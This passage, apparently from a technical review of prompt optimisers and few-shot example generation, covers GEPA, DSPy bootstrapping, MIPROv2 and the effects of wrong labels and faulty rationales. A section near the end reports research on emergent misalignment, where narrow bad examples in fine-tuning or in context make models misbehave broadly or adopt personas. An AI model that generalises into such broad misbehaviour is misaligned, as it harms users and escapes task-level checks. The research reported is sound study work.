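| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6% | 96.8% |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.6% | 86.4% |
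| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 90.0% |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 35.4% |

The most likely explanation is that some faults are much easier to see than others. If a prompt tells the solver to refuse and every output is a refusal, the cause is obvious. A format that puts the answer before the reasoning is harder to spot because the outputs look like bad arithmetic. When Liu, Xia and colleagues sorted GEPA's diagnoses by type, none concerned the order of the fields. Liu, Tang and colleagues also ran GSM8K in a mode that asks the solver to reason before it answers, so this fault probably could not have arisen in their tests.

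The strength of the reflector may have contributed, since Liu, Xia and colleagues used small ones, but it does not explain the last row of the table, where GEPA only partly recovered even with a strong reflector. Liu, Tang and colleagues blame a mismatch in output format, which ESPO fixed, reaching 91.4%. This would fit the idea that GEPA has particular trouble with format faults, but GEPA's prompt in that row may not have come from a fresh search. The paper describes a separate search for each solver, yet GEPA's final GSM8K prompt is exactly 660 characters long for four of the five solvers, and its prompt for another test set is exactly 2,845 characters long for the same four. The researchers may have reused prompts found for Sonnet, in which case the 35.4% reflects poor transfer between solvers rather than a failed search.

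The fall to 13.50% is also less certain than GEPA's failure to find the fault. During that search, the best validation score rose from 26% to 38%. Chance would very rarely produce a 24-point gap between validation and test on 50 problems, so something else must have differed. Accuracy also barely changed with the other reflector.

Each study used GEPA as the baseline for its own optimiser. In VISTA, the optimiser that Liu, Xia and colleagues propose, one model suggests several labelled causes for the failures. VISTA then rewrites the prompt to address each cause and keeps the rewrite that helps most. It reached 87.57% from the answer-first prompt. But its suggestions come mainly from a list of common faults that the researchers wrote, including putting the answer before the reasoning. Without the list, VISTA scored 22.97%. The researchers had to supply the diagnosis, and anyone who knew to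 look for this fault could have found it by reading the starting prompt.

### When optimisation helps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested six optimisation methods on systems made of several model calls. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, with Claude Haiku as the solver. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain prompt without examples. Prompts that were no better or worse than the plain prompt would also score below it about half the time, so this result does not mean that optimisation did harm. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points.

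How well prompt optimisation works may depend on the number of prompts in the system. In *MAS-PromptBench*, a test of prompt optimisation for groups of cooperating agents, GEPA improved a single agent on all five tasks. Its extension to several agents produced results ranging from large gains to severe drops, depending on the task and how the agents were connected.

An optimiser can only gain what the starting prompt leaves on the table. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, call this headroom and define it as

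$$H = s_{\max} - s_{\text{base}},$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the starting prompt's score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score that any prompt could reach with the same solver. Nobody can measure $s_{\max}$. Finding a better prompt shows that there was at least that much headroom, while a failed search may mean either that there was none or that the optimiser missed it.

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models, starting from one-line prompts. On competition mathematics, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. Qwen's gain came from solving more problems, while DeepSeek's came mainly from getting better at giving its final answer in a complete form that the scorer could read.

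GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 points on the same dataset, but their system had to search for the documents, and much of the optimised prompt was advice on writing search queries. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the solver ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. A gain reported on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to one's own task unless the solver and the set-up are similar too.

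### Which edits help and which harm

The largest study of individual edits is by Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected about 20,000 pairs of successive prompts from three optimisers and asked which changes went with a rise or fall in accuracy. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs, with adjustments for the earlier prompt's length, the solver, the dataset and similar differences. Four patterns survived a correction for the many comparisons:

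- On tasks that need a sequence of steps, edits that encouraged the solver to monitor its own reasoning went with a gain of 6.2 points.
- On the same tasks, edits that added irrelevant or redundant material went with a loss of 6.0 points.
- On arithmetic problems, added reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" went with a loss of 10.3 points.
- On logic problems, added requests to be brief or simple went with a loss of 8.3 points, possibly because they cut the reasoning short.

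None of this proves that the edits caused the changes. Optimisers usually make several edits at once, and they tend to add reminders when a prompt is already failing. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one dataset, where the drop before adjustment was 27.7 points, compared with only 1.9 on the other. Solvers also began at about 97% on these problems, so they had much more room to get worse than to improve. Still, the result matches what GEPA did with the answer-first prompt, where it kept adding reminders and left the real fault in place.

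Length alone does not seem to make prompts worse. Gong and Wen found that, on step-by-step tasks, higher word counts were associated with better performance and irrelevant material with worse performance. When Liu, Tang and colleagues limited the length of GEPA's prompts, the prompts became 38% shorter, but average accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. Including domain knowledge can help or hurt. Zhou and Cheng told the reflector either to write down domain knowledge from the examples or to leave it out. Scores were 6.2 points higher on HotpotQA with the knowledge written down, but 2.2 points lower on olympiad mathematics.

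Optimisers make their broadest changes at the start. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the first revision altered an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections, and later revisions altered 1.3. These smaller edits did not always improve the prompt. On a legal task about hearsay evidence, later rounds made small net gains on the cases the optimiser learned from, but test accuracy fell by more than five points.

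An edit can also improve performance on the task while breaking a requirement that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on prompts that also contained unscored requirements, such as valid citations in a fixed output format. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share of outputs with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. The optimised prompts had made the solver reason before writing the formatted answer, the same change that GEPA failed to find on GSM8K. Outputs were limited to 200 tokens, and 14% to 47% of them ended before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed nearly all of the damage and increased accuracy further. If the contract company's software reads only the first line of each output, a prompt that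 makes the solver reason first could help it judge the clauses better and still be useless to the company.

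## Generating few-shot examples and filling the context with them

An optimiser can also change the examples in a prompt. On a task that needs reasoning, a useful few-shot example contains the reasoning as well as the answer, but people often record only the answer. The contract company's lawyers, for instance, wrote only "compliant" or "non-compliant" beside each clause. The usual solution is to have a model write the reasoning and keep it if the final answer matches the label.

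### How DSPy bootstraps examples

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, call this bootstrapping. With the company's ten training clauses, it would work as follows:

1. A "teacher" program attempts the clauses. Unless the user chooses another one, the teacher is the same program that the examples should improve, so the solver learns from its own attempts.
2. DSPy records what the model reads and writes at each step.
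3. The scorer compares each final answer with the label, and DSPy drops the attempts that fail.
4. The attempts that pass become candidate examples. If the program has several steps, such as writing a search query and then answering a question, the text from each step becomes an example for that step, although nobody has labelled a good query.
5. In the version with random search, DSPy assembles several sets of examples, tries each set on the validation cases, and keeps the best one.

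GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% on the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with bootstrapped rationales and 72.4% with rationales written by people. The comparison slightly favours the bootstrapped rationales, because DSPy searched for the best set of them but drew the human-written ones at random. Still, the model's rationales were good enough that people didn't need to write any.

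Khattab and colleagues also tested a program with no separate field for reasoning. Two rounds of bootstrapping raised its accuracy on the development problems from 24.0% to 64.7%. When they read the prompts, they found that the examples let the model reason in the answer field. The scorer had passed such attempts because it checked only the final number. This did no harm on GSM8K, but it would break software that expects the field to contain only an answer.

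### What the filter misses

Suppose that 60% of the solver's attempts reason soundly and get the right answer. The other 40% reason badly but still hit the right answer one time in four. Then 70% of all attempts pass the scorer, and one in seven of those contains faulty reasoning. In general, if a share $s$ of attempts is sound and a faulty attempt gets the right answer with probability $g$, the faulty share of the examples that pass is

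$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

The filter here cuts the share of examples with faulty reasoning from 40% to 14%. But a prompt with four of the filtered examples, drawn independently, still has a 46% chance of containing at least one with faulty reasoning. If there were only two possible labels, a faulty attempt might reach the right label half the time. A quarter of the examples that pass would then have faulty reasoning, and the chance of at least one in four would rise to 68%.

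Giving the solver more tries can make this worse. Suppose it understands 60% of the clauses and reasons badly about the other 40% every time, again with one chance in four of guessing the right answer. If it gets up to four tries at each clause, it will guess right on 68% of the clauses it does not understand, and 31% of the examples that pass the filter will be faulty. With unlimited tries, that figure rises to 40%, the same as with no filter.

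If the label is wrong, the filter discards correct attempts and keeps those that repeat the error. One of the ten training clauses is an automatic renewal that the lawyer wrongly marked compliant. An attempt that accepts this clause passes the filter and goes into the pool of examples, along with its reasoning for the wrong answer.

A scorer that checks more than the answer would catch some of these errors. Khattab and colleagues give code for a scorer that also requires the answer to appear in a retrieved document. The company's lawyers could note which rule each rejected clause breaks, and the scorer could require the rationale to cite that rule. An attempt that rejects a clause for lacking a date would then fail if the real fault was the payment term.

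### MIPROv2's joint search

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, the method behind MIPROv2. It first bootstraps several sets of examples for each prompt in the system. As a shortcut, the researchers "assume the trace to be correct" if an output scores well. A model then reads a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the bootstrapped examples, and proposes several instructions.

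MIPRO then searches for the best combination of instructions and example sets. With ten instructions and ten example sets for each of two prompts, there are 10,000 combinations, too many to test individually. MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts from the results so far which combinations are likely to score well. MIPRO tests each chosen combination on a small random batch of the data. At intervals, it takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the full set. It returns the combination that scored best on the full set.

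With Llama 3 8B as the solver, examples usually helped more than instructions. On HotpotQA, the best method that tuned only instructions raised test accuracy from 36.1% to 39.3%, while the best one that tuned only examples raised it to 46.2%. Tuning both gave 46.4%. Instructions helped more than examples when Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added rules about the form of the answer, which varied by the type of answer, such as a person, date or place. Instructions alone then scored 14.6%, examples alone 10.4%, and both together 23.3%. A few examples cannot show every rule of that kind. Purchasing rules probably have the same problem, since four examples may not mention liability caps.

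On a heart disease dataset, examples raised accuracy from 26.8% to 79.2%. The task has only two possible answers, so 26.8% is well below what guessing would give. The solver may have been failing at something simpler than diagnosis, such as formatting its answer, and the examples may have fixed that.

### Generating examples without labels

Some methods do without the filter. Auto-CoT, introduced in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), needs only a list of questions and doesn't check whether the model's answers are right. It sorts the questions by similarity into groups, usually eight, and starts with the question nearest the centre of each group. It prompts the model to answer with the phrase "Let's think step by step". If the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale has at most five steps, the pair becomes an example.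 Otherwise, Auto-CoT tries the next question in the group.

The grouping is meant to spread the errors out. On a set of 600 arithmetic problems, GPT-3 got 21.3% wrong without examples, but in one of the eight groups it got 52.3% wrong. Choosing the examples most like the question at hand would give the solver several examples with the same mistake whenever the question came from that group. In one case, two examples calculated how long a chef needed to cook all the potatoes when the question asked only about the rest, and the solver made the same mistake on a similar question. Taking one question from each group limits the wrong examples to about one in eight.

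Auto-CoT matched or beat hand-written rationales on all ten datasets that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-3. However, the hand-written baseline used the same examples for five of the six arithmetic datasets, while Auto-CoT made new ones for each. Another version of Auto-CoT handles questions that arrive in batches. It answers the first batch without examples, adds its answers to a pool, and draws examples for each later batch from that pool. From the second batch on, it did about as well as the hand-written examples, without anyone reading or labelling anything.

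*Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models for Open-domain Multi-hop Reasoning* (2023) has the model write the questions in its examples too. The average score of Vicuna 13B, a small model of the time, still rose by 8.9 points to 21.5 on four sets of questions that take several facts to answer.

### Reinforced in-context learning

Few-shot prompts were short partly because early models could not read long ones. Once contexts reached hundreds of thousands of tokens, researchers began to fill them with hundreds of examples, which they call many-shot prompting. People rarely have hundreds of written rationales, so in 2024 Agarwal and colleagues proposed "reinforced" in-context learning. A model writes several rationales for each training question, and those that reach the correct answer go into the context. DSPy filters examples in much the same way, on a smaller scale. If one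 rationale in seven were faulty, a context with 200 examples would contain about 29 faulty rationales.

A variant that takes less compute shows the model the answer labelled correct and asks it to fill in the reasoning. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) uses this method because it needs only one attempt per question. No case is dropped, but the reasoning always has to reach the supplied answer. Given the company's mislabelled renewal clauses, the model would be asked to explain why automatic renewal complies with the rules, and it would probably produce a justification.

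*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 16 reasoning tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, starting from 75 labelled cases per task. Average accuracy was 74.2% with questions and answers alone, 74.1% with unfiltered rationales added, 78.7% with reasoning filled in from the known answer, and 79.6% with the reinforced method. In this comparison, model-written reasoning improved the average only when the label was used to produce or select it.

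A few examples accounted for much of the benefit. On one task, fewer than 20 well-chosen examples did almost as well as all 42. Wan, Zhou and colleagues used this finding to build BRIDGE, an optimiser that repeatedly searches for a small, effective set of examples and uses it to prompt the model to rewrite the rationales for all the training questions. The average reached 87.1%. Anyone who wants to check a long context could read the influential examples first, but finding them takes a search, and BRIDGE tries 32 sets in each round.

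### How many examples help

Adding examples helps most reliably when the task is sorting inputs into categories, but even there the gains eventually stop. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) found that they levelled off on a set of bank customers' questions with 77 categories. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3%. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Tang, Tuncel and colleagues had models sort software requirements by type, a task fairly similar to sorting contract clauses. They found that too many relevant examples made some models less accurate, and that the best number differed from model to model.

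On reasoning tasks the limit can come much earlier. In algebra tests with Gemini models, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that performance levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B performed much worse with a few examples than with none, and only partly recovered with more.

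Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested 16 to 128 examples with rationales, most of them on mathematics. Models without a built-in reasoning mode were unstable and often got worse as the number grew. The researchers conclude that reasoning models do benefit, but their results for two such models are mixed. These scores are percentages, with rationales that came with the datasets:

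| Solver and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

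Giving GPT-5.2 eight times as many examples raised its score by five points on the detective stories but did not raise it on geometry. Reordering 16 geometry examples so that each led more smoothly to the next raised the geometry score by five points. Order also mattered more as the number of examples grew, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite for sorting tasks.

Chung and colleagues also had models write their own rationales. These worked better than rationales from the datasets or from a stronger model, perhaps because a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. The advantage shrank as models improved.

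### Examples against instructions

Most research on prompt optimisers has focused on instructions. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued that this was a mistake. They started from the instruction "Let's think step by step" and gave each method the same number of trials. The examples were three of the solver's own correct attempts.

PaLM 2 averaged 60.3% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks with the starting prompt. The best instruction optimiser, ProTeGi, raised this to 68.1%, but a simple search over examples raised it to 72.9% with the instruction unchanged. Optimising both the instruction and the examples, with twice as many trials, gave 77.3%. Splitting the original number of trials between the two also worked better than using them all on either one. With the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, optimising examples still scored higher than optimising instructions,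 at 83.3% against 80.4%. Three well-chosen examples also did better than filling the context with every correct attempt, which scored 80.4% too.

Some of the improvement credited to instructions came from examples. ProTeGi's best prompt for judging the order of adjectives scored 84.5%, but the optimiser had copied several cases into it, including the solver's earlier wrong predictions. Without those cases the prompt scored 71.0%, while the cases alone scored 80.5%. The prompt also contained an invented memory aid, "ROYAL", which puts size before opinion, contradicting the list just above it. The search kept this contradiction because the prompt scored well with it.

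A year later, Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite. GEPA, which tunes only instructions, beat MIPROv2's joint search on all six of their tasks with both solvers, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. Wan, Sun and colleagues had found that optimised examples lost less of their validation score on the test set than optimised instructions did, but in the later study GEPA's instructions lost less than MIPROv2's prompts. Agrawal and colleagues credit both GEPA's design and newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on errors. Several of them had also worked on MIPRO, so the comparison did not simply come from a rival group.

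However, GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in much more than their use of examples, since MIPROv2 has no reflector to learn from failed attempts. Agrawal and colleagues tested the examples more fairly by running MIPROv2 with and without them on GPT-4.1 Mini. Examples raised the six-task average only from 57.1% to 58.7%. They added 20 points on HotpotQA but lowered the score by more than eight points on a task about protecting private information, and by about three on each of two others. No run added optimised examples to GEPA's instructions, so combining the two might do better still, as it did in 2024. For a recent model, it seems sensible to start with instructions and add examples only if they raise the score enough to justify a longer prompt and the work of checking it.

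### Default settings and where to correct examples

By default, DSPy's basic bootstrapping tool adds up to four bootstrapped examples and up to 16 labelled cases straight from the training set. It makes one round of attempts, and the scorer is optional. Without a scorer, the tool can't separate good attempts from bad. The random-search version requires a scorer and tries 16 candidate programs by default. Comet's *fewshot bayesian optimizer*, a similar tool, puts between two and eight examples in the prompt. By default, neither tool pauses for someone to approve the examples.

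Adding a pause to review the examples is easy. Khattab and colleagues describe the choice of which attempts to keep as "under user control". DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* explains that the tool attaches the chosen examples to each step of the program, which the user can then save and reload. Someone can open the saved program and correct or delete an example before anyone uses it. But the optimiser chose those examples as a set, so the edited prompt needs a new validation run.

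It is better to read the candidates before the search chooses among them. If seven of the company's ten training clauses produce a passing attempt, a lawyer can read all seven rationales in a few minutes and delete the bad ones, so that the search compares only sets of checked examples. A second lawyer who read a rationale defending automatic renewal would also notice the wrong label behind it. The timing matters even more with MIPROv2, because the model that writes the instructions reads bootstrapped examples first and can turn a faulty rationale into a rule. Deleting the example afterwards will leave that rule in the prompt.

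## Deciding whether generated examples need correcting

A lawyer can read seven rationales in a few minutes, but 200 take far longer, and a company that regenerates its examples for every new model has to start again each time. In some well-known experiments, models did nearly as well with wrong examples as with right ones, which suggests that the effort would be wasted. In others, wrong examples cut accuracy by half or more. The effect seems to depend largely on how much the solver needs the examples to do the task.

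### What a model takes from an example

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets where the model picks an answer from fixed options. Each prompt held 16 examples. Replacing every label with a random one lowered performance by no more than about five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even prompts whose examples all had wrong labels did better than prompts with no examples.

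Other changes reduced performance more. Swapping the example inputs for unrelated text cut scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels cut them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label directly. Removing the pairing of inputs with labels removed nearly all the benefit. The examples apparently helped by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

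A model that already knows how to tell a good film review from a bad one needs to learn little from examples. But Min and colleagues warn that examples may fail on a task whose rule the model has not already learned. A model would not have learned the contract company's minimum liability cap in training, for example.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this into a distinction between recognising a task and learning one. If a model only recognises the task, its answer $y$ to a new input $x$ depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the examples, but not on how they are paired:

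$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

Wrong labels then do no harm. If the model learns the task from the pairs, they do.

To separate recognising a task from learning it, the researchers tested models on three versions of 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels, and the second had random labels, so that only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers and omitted any description of the task, so the model had to learn from the pairs. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed as models grew or as the prompt gained examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well on the symbols as on the real labels. The accuracy lost to random labels therefore grew with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Min and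 colleagues had done most of their experiments on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

### Tasks on which wrong labels matter

Averages over many datasets can also hide large losses on a few. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results,

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

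where $s$ is the percentage of examples with a correct label. The average slope was 0.309, so ten more wrong labels in every hundred cost about three points. On individual datasets the slope ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest was for hate speech, where going from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model, by as much as 80 points.

The datasets with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones on which the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much. If wrong examples don't make a prompt perform worse, the correct ones may not be helping either. Yoo and colleagues also found that describing the task in more detail made wrong labels matter less, which is a reason to get the instructions right first.

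Consistently wrong labels can mislead a model more than random ones, which contradict one another. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped every "positive" and "negative" label in the examples. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it followed the examples over what it had learned in training. Small models mostly kept answering as before.

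Instruction training seemed to weaken this effect. The accuracy of Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31% with reversed labels, while the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below guessing. But text-davinci-002 had instruction training too, so this is weak reassurance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) later showed that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels restored the tendency to follow reversed labels. How far a current model follows wrong labels depends on training choices that its users cannot see.

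Wrong labels in examples can also harm small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learned a reversed mapping, but on two sets of film reviews, about 52% of their answers matched the reversed labels. With only two labels to choose from, they were right less than half the time, so the wrong examples had reduced their accuracy to about chance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), two models with just over a billion parameters gained little from correct labels and lost a lot when every label was wrong.

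### Wrong reasoning behind a right answer

Bootstrapped examples raise a different problem, since most of their errors are bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

The most encouraging result comes from Auto-CoT, which does not check its answers against labels. On a set of arithmetic problems, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy even when half the examples had wrong answers, provided the examples covered different kinds of question. Wrong examples did more harm when all the examples came from the same group of similar questions as the one to be answered. On the 128 problems that GPT-3 had got wrong without examples, it still failed on 25.8% when given random examples it had written itself, compared with 46.9% when given the ones most like the problem.

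They also tested examples whose parts did not belong together. With hand-written examples, accuracy was 91.7%. Shuffling the rationales between examples cut it to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers cut it to 17.0%. A wrong rationale that leads to its own wrong answer still shows the solver how to work towards an answer, but a rationale paired with an answer from another example teaches the solver to ignore the working. Something similar may happen in training. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), changing 25% of the rationales in a fine-tuning set to wrong ones, while keeping the pattern of reasoning, did no harm and even helped slightly.

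The experiment closest to using bootstrapped examples had less reassuring results. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted false steps into the rationales of three examples but left every question and answer correct, so all the examples would pass a scorer that checks only answers. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent and the number of false steps as a share of the original steps.

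| Task | No false steps | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into actions | 32.7 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 22.7 |
| Working out family relations | 45.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 |

True but irrelevant steps, such as a list of the Earth's oceans in the middle of a sum, did less damage than false ones. On base-9 addition they lowered accuracy to between 26.6% and 39.3%. Asking the model to correct its own answers did not reliably help. Taking a vote over several attempts usually helped, but it made almost no difference on the two addition tasks when the share of false steps was highest. Giving the model one correct rationale helped more. The model could compare the faulty rationales with the correct one and rewrite them, which improved accuracy by 17.8% on average. A lawyer who doesn't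 have time to fix every example could therefore write one correct example instead.

These results seem to conflict with *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), in which four or five examples with false rationales or answers had very little effect. The difference in tasks may explain this. Models have seen a lot of ordinary school mathematics and can solve it despite a few bad examples. Addition in base 9 is unfamiliar, and an example that wrongly adds in base 10 pushes the model towards a mistake it was already likely to make. The company's purchasing rules are more like base 9 addition. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, so the size of its drop in performance is a poor guide to how much a 2026 model's would drop.

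When the prompt grew to 40 examples, false rationales halved accuracy even on familiar tasks (GSM8K and questions about dates). With only a few examples, the model relies on what it already knows, but many consistent examples can outweigh that knowledge.

### Evidence from newer models

A model trained to reason at length before answering might be expected to notice a bad example. But it writes its reasoning after reading the examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025), which analyses why examples can backfire in such models, splits the process into two stages. With reasoning $z$, answer $y$ and examples $D$,

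$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D).$$

The examples appear in both factors, so a bad example can cause errors in the reasoning, or a wrong final answer even when the reasoning is sound.

Few studies have directly tested wrong examples on the strongest current models. The nearest evidence from late 2026 is *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which used correct examples. It tested Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma4-31B on images that contradict common knowledge. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count a probability near zero. With 16 examples, that probability rose dramatically, while results on ordinary images barely changed. Examples can evidently override strong expectations in recent models. This is useful for anyone with unusual purchasing rules, but a consistent set of wrong examples could presumably override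 correct expectations in the same way.

Learning from examples alone does not always work. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed the answers in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and found that this approach performed very poorly.

A correct example does not necessarily help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples and updated the answers to keep every example correct. Accuracy could still fall substantially on sentiment, logic and word problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. This is another reason to score a prompt again after correcting an example.

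### Misbehaviour learned from examples

The harm described so far is a lower score on the task, which a test can at least measure. Examples can also change how a model behaves on everything else.

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code became misaligned well beyond coding. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that narrow bad examples in the context can also produce broad misbehaviour while the weights stay the same. A scorer for the narrow task would not detect the broader misbehaviour, because its test cases cover only that task.

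Fine-tuning on harmless facts that together point to a historical figure can make a model adopt that figure's persona. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on LessWrong, reports that examples in context can produce a similar shift, but not with three of the original fine-tuning datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A model may therefore pick up a persona from a set of examples before it picks up a wrong rule.

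A few sloppy contract rationales are unlikely to cause misalignment. The risk is greater with a long list of examples that are all bad in the same way, such as code that passed its tests but has security holes. If someone needs such examples, for instance to teach a model to spot the holes, it may help to state that purpose in the prompt. In the fine-tuning experiments of Betley and colleagues, giving the insecure code a benign purpose, such as security teaching, prevented the misalignment.

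### Wrong labels and the gradient analogy

Wrong labels can also affect a prompt without any few-shot examples, because the reflector reads them when it writes instructions. Methods such as ProTeGi and TextGrad treat the reflector's criticism as a gradient. If $\theta$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the solver's output and $L$ its evaluation, the reflector first describes how the output should change and then how the prompt should change to bring that about, by analogy with the chain rule:

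$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}.$$

In response to the last request, the model applies the criticism to the prompt, which is the equivalent of a training step. If criticism really behaved like a gradient, wrong labels would lead to changes in the prompt that lower accuracy.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), logic puzzles about liars (Web of Lies), and sums with invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic). Each search used 30 training questions in batches of three. In some runs, they gave the reflector wrong labels throughout: the next option in the list for science, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true result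 plus a random number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic.

They ran 30 trials of each configuration without validation, so every rewrite replaced the previous prompt. They ran only five with validation, which used many more tokens. In those trials, the search generated three candidate prompts per batch, scored them on 50 questions, and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt.

Wrong training labels caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons (the lowest p-value was about 0.2, against a threshold of 0.0125). Another 12 comparisons, in which an LLM critic wrote the evaluations, also showed no significant loss. Even 100 rounds of training on wrong labels did not produce prompts that reproduced them. Removing the labels did hurt performance on Web of Lies when there was no validation, so in that case wrong labels were more useful to the reflector than no labels.

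Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly learns general things, such as following the format, reasoning step by step, not giving up too soon and keeping within the length limit. It rarely learns anything from individual questions. Their other results fit this. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any data raised accuracy on science and arithmetic. Splitting the rewrite into three gradient-like requests instead of one made a significant difference only on Web of Lies, again without validation.

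The evidence is much stronger for searches without validation. Those comparisons had 30 trials on each side and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). Comparisons with validation had five trials on each side and a 12% chance, so they would probably miss a large loss. The weaker evidence is more relevant because optimisers such as GEPA do validate.

The researchers also found one sign of harm. When the training labels were wrong, gradient-like searches were less accurate on arithmetic if they validated on wrong labels rather than correct ones (p = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). Only six of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five give a gap at least as large as the one observed. However, the researchers made six such comparisons across the three datasets, and chance alone would produce at least one result below the threshold about 14%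 of the time. They found no significant harm in six similar comparisons with an LLM critic.

Correct validation labels probably matter more than correct training labels. A wrong training label can only lead the optimiser to propose a bad edit, which validation may reject, but a wrong validation label distorts the scores used to choose the final prompt. If there is time to correct only one set, it should be the validation set.

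These results don't settle the company's problem with automatic renewal. The wrong labels for the puzzles and sums followed no rule, so no instruction could have raised the score by reproducing them. The wrong science labels did follow a rule, but a reflector would not propose "choose the option after the correct one". By contrast, "Automatic renewal is acceptable" is short, plausible and consistent with every label the reflector sees. The study also left out few-shot examples, so it is evidence only about instructions.

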